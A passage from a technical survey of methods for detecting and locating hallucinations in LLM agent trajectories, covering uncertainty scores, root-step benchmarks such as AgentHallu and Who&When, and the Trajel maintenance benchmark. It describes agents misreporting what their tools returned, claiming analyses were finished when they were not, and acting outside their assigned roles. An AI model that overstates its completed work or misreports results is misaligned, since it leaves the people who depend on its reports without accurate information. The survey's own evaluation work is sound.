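In the example this is 0.64 + 0.16*ρ*, which is 0.80 when *ρ* is 1 and 0.60 when *ρ* is −0.25, the lowest correlation possible here. A detector that examines each step alone doesn't provide *ρ*. Lin and colleagues state as a proposition that multiplying perfectly calibrated step scores can give a trajectory score that is too high or too low.

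The correct product uses conditional probabilities, multiplying the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. The proposition also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that notices a failed tool call and tries again can still succeed, which further weakens the link between step scores and the final result.

Errors seem to cluster in the same runs, much as false claims cluster within a long answer. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving an object. A planning program computed the agent's distance from its goal after each step, and they counted a step as right if it didn't increase that distance. If errors were independent, multiplying the average success rates of Qwen3.5-9B's first 20 steps would give the share of runs with all 20 right.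 The product was 49%, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

Multiplying an agent's confidence across steps underestimates its chance of success when errors cluster and overestimates it when the agent is overconfident. An agent that states a confidence of 0.95 at each of 20 steps implies a 36% chance of getting them all right. If each step is independently right 90% of the time, the true chance is 12%. In a companion test with chains of four unrelated questions, the calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over the chain. Most of that error came from overconfidence.

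#### False alarms over 20 steps

False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task, as noted earlier. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, again independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 correct steps is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64.

False alarms would interrupt nearly two-thirds of flawless runs. To reduce that share to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of correct steps, or one in 390. With a threshold that strict, the detector would usually miss many more real errors.

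The share of runs interrupted also depends on whether false alarms are independent across steps. If they all fell in the same runs, for instance because the detector reacted to an unusual customer, only 5% of runs would be interrupted. A developer can find the true share by counting interruptions in complete, correct runs, but not from a false-alarm rate measured on separate steps.

### Stated confidence against the step number

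A developer could also ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these stated probabilities with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. They fitted the baseline on other runs by the same agent.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with a limit of six steps per question. In the other experiments, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B attempted ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success, with the steps of all runs pooled.

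| | Stated probability of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

Stated probability didn't consistently rank runs better than the baseline, step number, and the result depended on the model and the task. It did slightly better on the questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It did clearly worse on the household tasks, and higher stated confidence was associated with failure for Llama-3.1-8B. When Lin and colleagues repeated the question experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, stated probability did rank runs better than step number, but it was far too high.

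The step number predicts failure well on household tasks because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Pooling steps from all runs exaggerates this, since long failing runs contribute the most steps. This baseline assigns the same risk to every run at step 10, so it can't distinguish a run that has gone wrong from one that hasn't at that step. It is a useful check on other scores, because a score that can't beat it may only be tracking elapsed time.

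Pooling also hides changes in calibration. On the HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B's stated probability of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall calibration error, 0.125, does not show this reversal. Stated confidence was too high late in the run in all four experiments, though the Gemini experiment had only 13 late steps.

In the household runs, the agents gave little warning of their errors. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' reported confidence in that step averaged about 0.85. The agent later recovered in around 60% of these runs, but at most 10% of them ended in success, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps.

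### Carrying uncertainty forward: SAUP and UProp

Some researchers have responded by building scores that take the connections between steps into account. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight that depends on the agent's situation. With *U*<sub>i</sub> as the uncertainty of step *i*, *W*<sub>i</sub> as its weight and *N* as the number of steps, the score is

*U* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*W*<sub>i</sub>*U*<sub>i</sub>)²).

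Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. A method that uses only the last step gives 0.1. With equal weights of 1, SAUP gives 0.37, because squaring emphasises the uncertain middle step. Raising that step's weight to 2 increases the score to 0.70.

Each step's uncertainty comes from token probabilities. To set the weights, a small language model measures how far the agent has drifted from the original question and how poorly each action fits the observation that followed. A statistical model then uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. People have to label example trajectories to train the statistical model.

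Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that ran on Llama 3 models and GPT-4o and answered questions using Wikipedia or Google. The largest gain they report is an AUROC 20% higher than that of existing methods. Because these tasks involve looking things up, they are closer to question answering than tasks that involve changing records are.

Bouchard and Chauhan tried several scores modelled on SAUP in their customer-service tests. The best averaged an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.53 for the last turn's token probabilities. They don't treat this as a fair test of SAUP, because their agents' records had no separate reasoning text and they had no labelled situations to train on. The result does suggest that the weighting formula alone is not enough.

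Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from information theory. They split the uncertainty of a decision *y*<sub>t</sub> into an intrinsic part, which remains once the earlier decisions are known, and a part inherited from those decisions:

*H*(*y*<sub>t</sub>) = *H*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>) + *I*(*y*<sub>t</sub>; *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

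Here *H* is entropy and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the current one. Suppose the hotel's payments agent is equally likely to report that the bank data are complete or incomplete, and the planner always cancels if they are complete and waits if they are incomplete. Once the planner has read the report, the entropy of its decision is zero, so a method that examined only that step would rate the decision as certain. Before the report, the entropy is 0.69, all of which is inherited from the uncertainty about what the payments agent will report.

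Calculating the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step, picks one at random and continues from there. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed in wording from the decision it picked. The procedure runs ten times, so a 20-step task would need about 2,000 generations.

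Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-Nano. On tasks in a Linux operating system, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best existing score, plain entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. When the researchers removed the inherited part, UProp's average on the Linux tasks fell to 0.718. This drop exaggerates the value of the inherited part, since plain entropy reached 0.748 without it. UProp improves on existing methods by about 0.02 to 0.04 and requires a large amount of computation.

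UProp also can't carry forward uncertainty that was absent from the agent's output. If the payments agent makes the same false report every time, UProp passes no uncertainty to the planner, and the report gets a low uncertainty score at both steps.

### Scores for agents on closed models

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that many deployed agents can't use SAUP or UProp because their developers lack the model's probabilities, labelled trajectories or the time to resample every step. Their remaining option is to ask the agent how confident it is, even though Lin and colleagues found such self-reports overconfident.

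Matsnev asks for separate scores for the agent's confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might be unsure because many shirts look suitable or because the user hasn't given a size, and only the missing size calls for a question to the user. If the uncertainty about the request exceeds a threshold, the program makes the agent ask.

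In a version of ALFWorld where half the requests lacked necessary details, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right time by 73% over prompting for a single confidence number, averaged over five models. The failure at the hotel was different because the manager's request was complete. Low uncertainty about the request would have been correct, and the payments agent could still have reported high confidence in a message that left out the warning.

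## AgentHallu: finding the step where an agent first went wrong

An uncertainty score can show that a run will probably fail, but the developer still has to search the whole record for the step that caused the failure. The developer needs to find that step to repair the system or restart the task from a point before the error.

Locating an error can be hard even when detecting it is easy. Anyone who has the right answer to a question can see that an agent's answer is wrong, but the mistake may lie in any of, say, 30 earlier steps. *CoLFA* (2026), which introduces a method for analysing failed runs, points out that errors spread into later steps, so a step with false content is not necessarily where the decisive error occurred.

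### The definition of the root step

The usual definition is counterfactual. Take a trajectory *τ* with the result *y*(*τ*), and let *y*\* be the right result. Replace step *t* with a correct version, keep the earlier steps as they were, and run the rest again to get a new trajectory *τ*<sup>(*t*)</sup>. The steps whose correction rescues the run form the set

*H*(*τ*) = {*t* : *y*(*τ*) ≠ *y*\* and *y*(*τ*<sup>(*t*)</sup>) = *y*\*},

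and the root step is the earliest member of *H*(*τ*).

In the hotel example, steps 1 and 2 contained no errors. The table shows the probable effect of correcting each of the other steps.

| Corrected step | What follows | Booking 131 |
|---|---|---|
| 3. The payments agent reports that data are missing | The planner waits for the data, then cancels only 114 | Kept |
| 4. The bookings agent cancels only 114 | The planner reports one cancellation | Kept |
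| 5. The planner admits that the data were incomplete | The manager learns of the mistake | Lost |

*H* contains steps 3 and 4. The root step is the earlier of the two, step 3, so the payments agent is blamed. Step 4 is in *H* even though the bookings agent did exactly what the planner told it to do.

### Who and When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, posed this problem for multi-agent systems. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts at general assistant tasks by 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems for particular questions. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web, read files and write code. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

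The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same agent and step in three ways.

- It read the whole log at once and named both.
- It read the log step by step and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then halved that part again until one step was left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests with and without the right answer to the task.

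| | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| By halves | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent at fault, which requires comparing what several agents did. It worked poorly for identifying the step, and did worse than guessing on the generated systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty picking out one detail from a long text. Averaged over both kinds of system, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

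The answers were more useful when combined. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer with hundreds of failed runs could learn which agent to improve first, even if most of the individual verdicts were wrong.

These figures are now out of date, and they were partly due to the labels and prompts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt. They also reviewed 29 of the logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some of these contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly, or the labelled step contained no clear error. GPT-5 matched the label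 in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

### How Liu and colleagues built AgentHallu

Liu and colleagues extended the problem to hallucination in January 2026. Their benchmark, AgentHallu, has 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, some with one agent and some with several. The agents answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics, and worked on general assistant and tool-use tasks. Most ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The trajectories average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43.

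The researchers discarded runs with only one or two steps, and also runs that stopped without an answer, because those failures are obvious. They then had four language models judge each remaining run, and dropped the runs where all four agreed on both the verdict and the responsible step.

Ten annotators trained in AI compared each final answer with the correct one. If it was wrong, they traced the error back through the record to the step that caused it, categorized the error and wrote an explanation. To help them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written worked solutions, and language models had suggested a responsible step for them to verify.

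Below are the five categories, each with the average percentage of root steps found by five proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

| Category | Typical error | Trajectories | Average of five | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan relies on an invented fact or divides the task wrongly | 67 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Retrieval | The agent searches for the wrong thing, finds false material or misreports what it finds | 82 | 34.6 | 45.1 |
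| Reasoning | An inference or calculation is wrong | 118 | 54.9 | 64.4 |
| Human interaction | False information from the user enters the run | 73 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Tool use | The agent omits a call, makes a needless one, gets an argument wrong or makes conflicting calls at once | 103 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| All | | 443 | 35.7 | 41.1 |

### What the 13 models could locate

Liu and colleagues gave 13 models the task and the full trajectory, but not the correct answer. Each model had to decide whether the trajectory was hallucinated and, if so, identify the root step and explain the error. If a model judged a hallucinated trajectory to be sound, it counts as a miss, whereas HaluCheck's root-step scores exclude such cases.

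The best model under this standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 41.1% of the root steps, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Its explanations averaged 2.4 out of 5. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, and most of the older ones did worse than guessing.

GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 for deciding whether a trajectory was hallucinated, 70.2%, but it found only 32.7% of the root steps, fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering raised its detection F1 from 51.8% to 58.6%, but raised its accuracy in locating the root step only from 21.2% to 23.5%.

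Tool-use errors were by far the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% accuracy on them, according to the paper's results table, although the introduction gives that figure as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Gemini scored 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 19.4%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% expected from guessing. The annotators' initial agreement about the step was higher on tool-use tasks, at 85.4%, than on any other kind, so unclear labels probably don't explain the low scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble keeping track of how each call changed the environment. An omitted call is probably also hard to locate because it leaves no false statement in the record for a judge to find.

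The hotel's error would count as a retrieval error, because the payments agent misreported what its search returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the other models on these errors.

#### Reading step by step

The researchers also gave three of the models the trajectory one step at a time and stopped at the first step the model flagged.

| | Root steps found, standard | Root steps found, step by step | Input tokens, standard | Input tokens, step by step |
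|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |

GPT-5's 42.7% is slightly higher than Gemini's score under the standard prompt, but GPT-5 used 3.4 times as many tokens as it did under that prompt. Liu and colleagues did not test Gemini with this method, so Gemini might have scored higher still. The method barely changed how well the models judged whole trajectories, and GPT-5's F1 fell by 1.7 points.

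A step-by-step judge uses only what has happened so far, so it could in principle run alongside an agent and stop it before a harmful action. The 42.7% figure is weak evidence of how well that would work, because it covers only hallucinated trajectories and a live monitor would also stop some sound ones.

#### Longer trajectories

Accuracy was lower on longer trajectories. GPT-5 found 40.3% of root steps in trajectories of up to five steps and 23.9% in those of 11 or more. The average for three models fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Part of this drop is unavoidable because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from, which also makes random guessing less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra material also distracts the judge. Most of these trajectories are short compared with the work that agents do now, which can take a skilled person a day or more. The results for long trajectories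 therefore matter most, but they are based on only 141 cases.

### How the design affects the scores

Three models' F1 scores for detecting hallucinations were about 18 points lower on average on AgentHallu than on HaluEval, FELM and RAGTruth, which are older benchmarks made of single answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to AgentHallu's long trajectories and wider range of errors. But they had also removed cases on which four judges agreed, and they didn't filter the older benchmarks in the same way for this comparison, so some of the gap must come from the filter.

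The filter also lowers scores for locating errors. Gemini found the right step in 182 of the 443 hallucinated trajectories, or 41.1%. If the researchers had put back a hypothetical 300 hallucinated trajectories on which all four judges had named the right step, Gemini would have scored 482 of 743, or 65%. AgentHallu therefore measures performance on disputed cases rather than on an agent's ordinary failures.

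The filtering also affects the models unequally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B were the four judges, and every remaining trajectory is one that at least one of them got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors played no part in this selection. On the other hand, GPT-5 and Gemini had helped to write the solutions that guided the annotators, which may have biased the labels towards their own interpretations.

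The annotators initially agreed on whether a trajectory was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, but on the root step in only 77.9%. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. The 77.9% figure roughly indicates how well-defined the task is, and the best models still score far below it. The annotators had some advantage in this comparison, because they knew the right answers and the models did not.

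#### Errors that do not change the answer

AgentHallu counts a trajectory as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. If the guest with booking 131 had never paid, the payments agent's claim that the bank data were complete would still have been false, but the cancellation would have been right. AgentHallu would then label the whole trajectory as not hallucinated, and a judge that flagged the claim would be marked wrong. Badave and colleagues' definition would count the claim as a hallucination whether or not the guest had paid.

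Agents often make errors that do not by themselves decide the outcome. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 1,828 multi-agent trajectories for such errors and found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs. Only 15.3% of all the errors it found were fabrications, and the rest were mostly failed tool calls and wrong or needless actions. The agents often corrected or worked around their errors, but 51 of the 225 errors in the successful runs carried into later steps uncorrected, and similar errors could cause another run to fail.

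### What happens when researchers rerun the task

Confirming that a step is the root step, as defined, requires correcting it and rerunning the agent. The annotators of Who&When and AgentHallu instead read the records and judged what a correction would have achieved. Researchers who did rerun the agents found the definition harder to apply than it looks.

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, tested it on 141 failed attempts by an agent to answer questions about proteins. A program checked the agent's claims against scientific literature and the web, replaced false ones with corrections, restored the agent's memory from just before the edit and let it continue. The program could correct several claims at once if one was not enough, but only 65 of the 141 runs (46.1%) then ended in the right answer. The other 76 have no confirmed root step. For instance, an agent may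 make two independent errors that would each spoil the result, so correcting only one of them does not fix it.

Some failures, by contrast, can be repaired at more than one step. Ma and colleagues edited suspected steps in failed Magentic-One runs and continued the runs from there. This turned 18% to 28% of the failures into successes, depending on the dataset, and several different edits could each repair the same run. Calling the earliest of these steps the root step is therefore a convention and does not mean that the others mattered less.

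Chance is a further difficulty, because an agent may do something different each time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restarted 536 failed multi-agent runs from the beginning without correcting anything, and the same failure recurred in only 68% of attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. A successful rerun therefore doesn't prove that the correction was responsible. A fairer measure of a step's effect is

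P(right result | step *t* corrected) − P(right result | step *t* unchanged),

where both probabilities come from rerunning everything after step *t*.

In the MASIF study, Huang and colleagues reran the rest of each failed attempt with and without a correction. For one team of agents answering multiple-choice questions, the reruns rescued 1% of failures without a correction and 42% with one. When the same kind of team solved arithmetic word problems, the figures were 42.1% and 49.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who tested only the corrected reruns on the word problems would have named a root step in almost half of the failures, mostly by luck.

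The multiple-choice result also casts doubt on labels based only on reading. The judge had classed all these errors as not decisive, yet correcting them made two-fifths of the failed runs succeed.

The original wording of the definition does not depend on chance, but it creates another problem. Zhang and colleagues specify that the actions after the corrected step are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this lets a faultless agent finish the task, which could rescue almost any run. If the hotel's planner had made a harmless typing error in step 1, correcting it and continuing without mistakes would save booking 131, and step 1 would count as the root step. The annotators evidently used common sense and looked for serious mistakes.

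### Fuller logs

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable diagnosis impossible for at least 21% of its logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, including a coding agent. For every step, it records the instructions, earlier messages and tool results the agent received, as well as the settings of the whole system.

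A GPT-4o judge that could open any step found 30% of the responsible steps when these full records showed both inputs and outputs, and 17% when it saw only outputs. The 76% improvement the paper reports is relative. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent rose from 54% to 66%. Inputs matter for tracing the hotel's error because a log of outputs would contain the payments agent's statement that the data were complete but might omit the warning that contradicts it.

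In another test, the judge proposed up to three suspect steps, and a program replayed the run with a hint that steered the agent away from the suspected mistake. The judge then checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, or to 27.6% when the judge was not given the task's correct answer.

Two of the results complicate those from AgentHallu. GPT-4o found only 16.7% of the responsible steps when it read the record step by step, compared with 28.1% when it read the whole record at once. Chen and colleagues suspect that their long records, with full inputs, overwhelmed the model when it read them step by step. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% for errors late in the run but 8% for early errors, which developers would most like to catch and which may show no visible effect until much later.

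The two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues look for the step where the false claim originated, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose the hotel had an auditor agent that was supposed to compare every planned cancellation with the bank's warnings, and the auditor approved the cancellation of booking 131. The payments agent's message would still be the root step under Liu and colleagues' rule. Chen and colleagues' rule would select the auditor's approval instead, because the system could have recovered until then. A developer might reasonably want to repair both the source of the false claim and the last safeguard that failed.

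*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, a small classifier trained on labelled failures. It found only 27.1% of the responsible steps in TraceElephant, where the failures are natural, but the same design found 90.9% on a benchmark of planted errors.

### Following causes through the log

Another way to handle long logs is to work out which steps depended on which before looking for the step that caused the error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models and no extra training.

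1. A model lists every step that looks wrong, including minor slips.
2. It draws a graph of dependencies around them. An arrow runs from one step to a later one if the model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses the graph and the full log to propose a responsible step.
4. A second model examines the steps connected to that one. It writes corrected versions of the steps and predicts how the run would have ended if the first *i* steps had been right and the rest unchanged.

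The program scores each predicted ending by *S*(*i*), its similarity in meaning to the right answer when the first *i* steps are corrected. It credits step *i* with the gain *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1). If the similarity is 0.30 with the first two steps corrected, 0.35 with three and 0.90 with four, step 4 gets a credit of 0.55 and is the most likely source of the error.

In one Magentic-One run, the task was to find the character missing from a short computer program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned an incomplete description of the programming language, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed it on. At step 12, the assistant made up a solution from this, and the system gave the wrong character. DCFA chose step 12. The agents could still have looked up the missing definitions after step 8, but the invented solution hid that anything was missing.

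Wang and colleagues tested DCFA on Who&When with six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the short logs from generated systems, DCFA found an average of 44.8% of the responsible steps, compared with 32.3% for the best earlier method. In the long Magentic-One logs, the figures were 20.7% and 16.7%. DCFA took about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, while the earlier method took 31 seconds and 12,000 tokens. Most of the gain came from the graph. Without the fourth stage, DCFA took about the same time and number of tokens as the earlier method and was only about three percentage points less accurate than the full version.

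DCFA uses a language model to predict the effect of each correction instead of rerunning the agents, so the credit it gives a step is only as accurate as those predictions. It also needs the right answer to score them, so it is useful to developers examining known failures but not for monitoring live work. Wang and colleagues add that it may have trouble with errors that come from a model's hallucinations rather than from the way the agents work together.

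## Trajel: hallucinations in a multi-agent system for industrial maintenance

Most benchmarks covered so far use general assistant tasks, web searches or simulated customer service. Trajel, which Badave and colleagues at IBM and Columbia University published in May 2026, is the closest test yet of hallucination detectors on a team of agents doing engineering work. Its trajectories come from agents that answer questions about maintaining industrial cooling equipment.

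### Four specialist agents

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the simulated environment in which these agents run. The environment contains about 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers (machines that cool water for air conditioning) and two air-handling units. It also has 53 records of how such equipment fails and about 4,200 maintenance work orders. Four agents specialise in different parts of this data.

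- The IoT agent finds the sensors on a machine and downloads their readings.
- The FMSR agent (for "failure mode to sensor relations") works out which sensors could reveal a given fault, such as an overheating compressor.
- The TSFM agent (for "time series foundation model") forecasts readings and looks for anomalies in them.
- The WO agent searches past work orders and recommends maintenance.

A coordinating agent divides the user's request among the specialists. In one arrangement, it calls one specialist at a time and reads the answer before choosing the next. In the other, it plans all the steps first, and a summarising agent writes the final answer. The only fixed rule about order is that the TSFM agent needs data from the IoT agent, so a detector has to infer the right sequence from the task.

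### The chiller run

One task is to determine whether the condenser water flow of Chiller 6 showed any anomalies in the week of 27 April 2020. The run has four steps.

1. The IoT agent downloads the chiller's sensor history for that week. The observation gives the name of the saved file.
2. The IoT agent lists the contents of the file and confirms that they include the condenser water flow.
3. The TSFM agent calls the anomaly-detection tool on that sensor. The observation is empty.
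4. The summarising agent decides to summarise the findings "based on the results" and tells the user that there were anomalies.

There were no results to summarise. The agent implied that the analysis had finished and reported an anomaly that no tool had found, which Badave and colleagues count as two kinds of hallucination. The water flow may really have been abnormal that week, in which case the answer was true but unsupported by the evidence.

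A person who read only the answer would see nothing wrong with it, but comparing it with the third observation immediately reveals the problem. This check does not require a language model, because a rule in ordinary software could stop the summarising agent whenever a required tool returns nothing.

Agents in AssetOpsBench fairly often overstate what they have completed. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for new kinds of failure in 881 trajectories, and it flagged 122 cases of such overstatement.

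### Five types and the context each one needs

Trajel's five types of hallucination differ in how much of the record a detector needs to identify them. In the table, the factual example comes from the instructions to Trajel's LLM judge, and the procedural example comes from the chiller run. The others are hypothetical.

| Type | Error | Example | What a detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the true data | An agent finds 32°C and reports 52°C | The step and the true data |
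| Referential | An agent refers to something absent from the earlier steps | It cites a forecast that nobody ran | The history |
| Logical | A conclusion does not follow from its premises | It infers a fault from normal readings | The history |
| Procedural | An agent skips, reorders or invents a required step | It reports on an analysis that returned nothing | The history and the prescribed workflow |
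| Scope | An agent acts or makes a claim outside its role | The IoT agent orders a repair | All of the above and the agents' roles |

Procedural and scope errors extend the idea of hallucination beyond false statements. If an agent skips a safety check and never mentions it, every sentence in the record may still be true. If the hotel's payments agent had cancelled booking 114 itself, that would have been a scope error, because the cancellation was correct but the wrong agent made it. A detector that only checks claims against evidence would probably miss both errors.

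The boundaries are less clear in practice. The chiller run is a counterexample to Badave and colleagues' claim that a detector can find a factual error from a single step. Step 4 doesn't show that step 3 returned nothing, so a detector would need either the earlier observation or its own analysis of the sensor data.

### What the reviewers found

The dataset has 225 trajectories from six models, which the paper identifies only by number. Five of the models attempted all or nearly all of the 42 tasks, and the sixth has only 15 trajectories. One person reviewed each trajectory, usually in 8 to 12 minutes. The reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the trajectories, and the rate for individual models ranged from 52.4% to 81.0%.

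Procedural errors were the most common type (95 cases), followed by factual (65), scope (49), logical (21) and referential (17) errors. Nearly half of the hallucinated trajectories had more than one type of error. The types also varied by model, with scope errors in 18 of one model's 27 hallucinated trajectories but only 2 of another's 22.

The reviewers also marked where each hallucination arose, placing 70 in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in thoughts and 11 in observations. Procedural errors arose most often in actions (47.5%) and factual errors in responses (40.3%), so a monitor that checked only actions or only the final response would miss many errors of the other type.

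Hallucinations were most frequent in the third subtask of a run and became rarer after that. Badave and colleagues suggest that the risk grows as context accumulates and then falls as the remaining work narrows. A simpler explanation is that fewer runs have a sixth or seventh subtask. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many runs reached each subtask.

### A judge that knew the answer

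An LLM judge labelled the same trajectories and found 141 of the 153 hallucinated ones, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Its F1 of 0.855 is only slightly above the 0.812 for flagging every trajectory. Its advantage is larger on macro-F1, which also counts performance on sound trajectories (0.72 against 0.41).

For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of sound cases it passes. The judge's AUROC is therefore (0.92 + 0.49)/2, or 0.71.

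Even this figure probably overstates how well the judge would work in a plant. The judge's prompt included the expected answer to each task, which AssetOpsBench supplies along with a description of the steps a good agent should take. An engineer who asks a new question about a chiller has no expected answer to give the judge.

#### How far the judge and the reviewers agreed

The judge and the human reviewer agreed on 176 of 224 trajectories, or 78.6%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since both flagged most trajectories. Two raters who flagged 79% and 68% of trajectories independently of each other would agree on 60.6%. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

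κ = (0.786 − 0.606)/(1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.46.

The kappa of 0.46 indicates moderate agreement between a person and a language model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed, and a disagreement could be the judge's mistake, the reviewer's mistake or an unclear case.

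The agreement may also be too high, because some reviewers may have looked at the judge's verdict before making up their minds. Badave and colleagues call the human review blind, but according to their appendix, each reviewer's file contained the verdict. Reviewers were told to ignore it at first, then compared it with their own findings.

#### Results by type

The judge's accuracy varied greatly between types. The last column gives the F1 for flagging every trajectory as having that type of error.

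| Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.784 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Factual | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.719 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Scope | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.719 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Logical | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.258 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Referential | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.222 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The judge found only 3 of the 17 referential errors and 4 of the 21 logical ones. Both types are rare, which lowers their F1, as the last column shows, but doesn't explain the poor recall. With so few cases, the estimates are rough, and the true recall for referential errors could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%.

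Badave and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much context each type of error requires. They argue that logical and referential errors are hard to detect because a detector has to connect several steps. But in their own classification, procedural and scope errors require even more context, and the judge did well on both. When they discuss the kappas, they contradict this classification by describing procedural and scope errors as needing only local evidence.

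The expected answer more likely explains the good procedural score, because it shows the judge which steps the agent should have taken. Differences in wording may also matter. The paper defines a referential error as a reference to something absent from the earlier steps, but the judge's prompt defines it as a reference to something that doesn't exist. Citing a real sensor that didn't appear in the earlier steps would be an error only under the paper's definition. The prompt also defines a scope error as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, and doesn't mention the agents' roles. The judge's F1 of 0.719 on scope errors is therefore weak evidence that it can tell when an agent has exceeded its role.

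Even when the judge and reviewer both flagged a trajectory, they chose exactly the same types in only 58.2% of cases. The disagreement matters to a developer because a procedural error calls for changing the workflow, while a factual one may call for checking the agent's answers more carefully against the data.

### Three trained classifiers

Badave and colleagues also trained three classifiers that read different amounts of each trajectory. BERT, a small language model, reads one step at a time. An entailment model compares each step with the steps before it. Longformer, a model designed for long texts, reads the whole trajectory at once.

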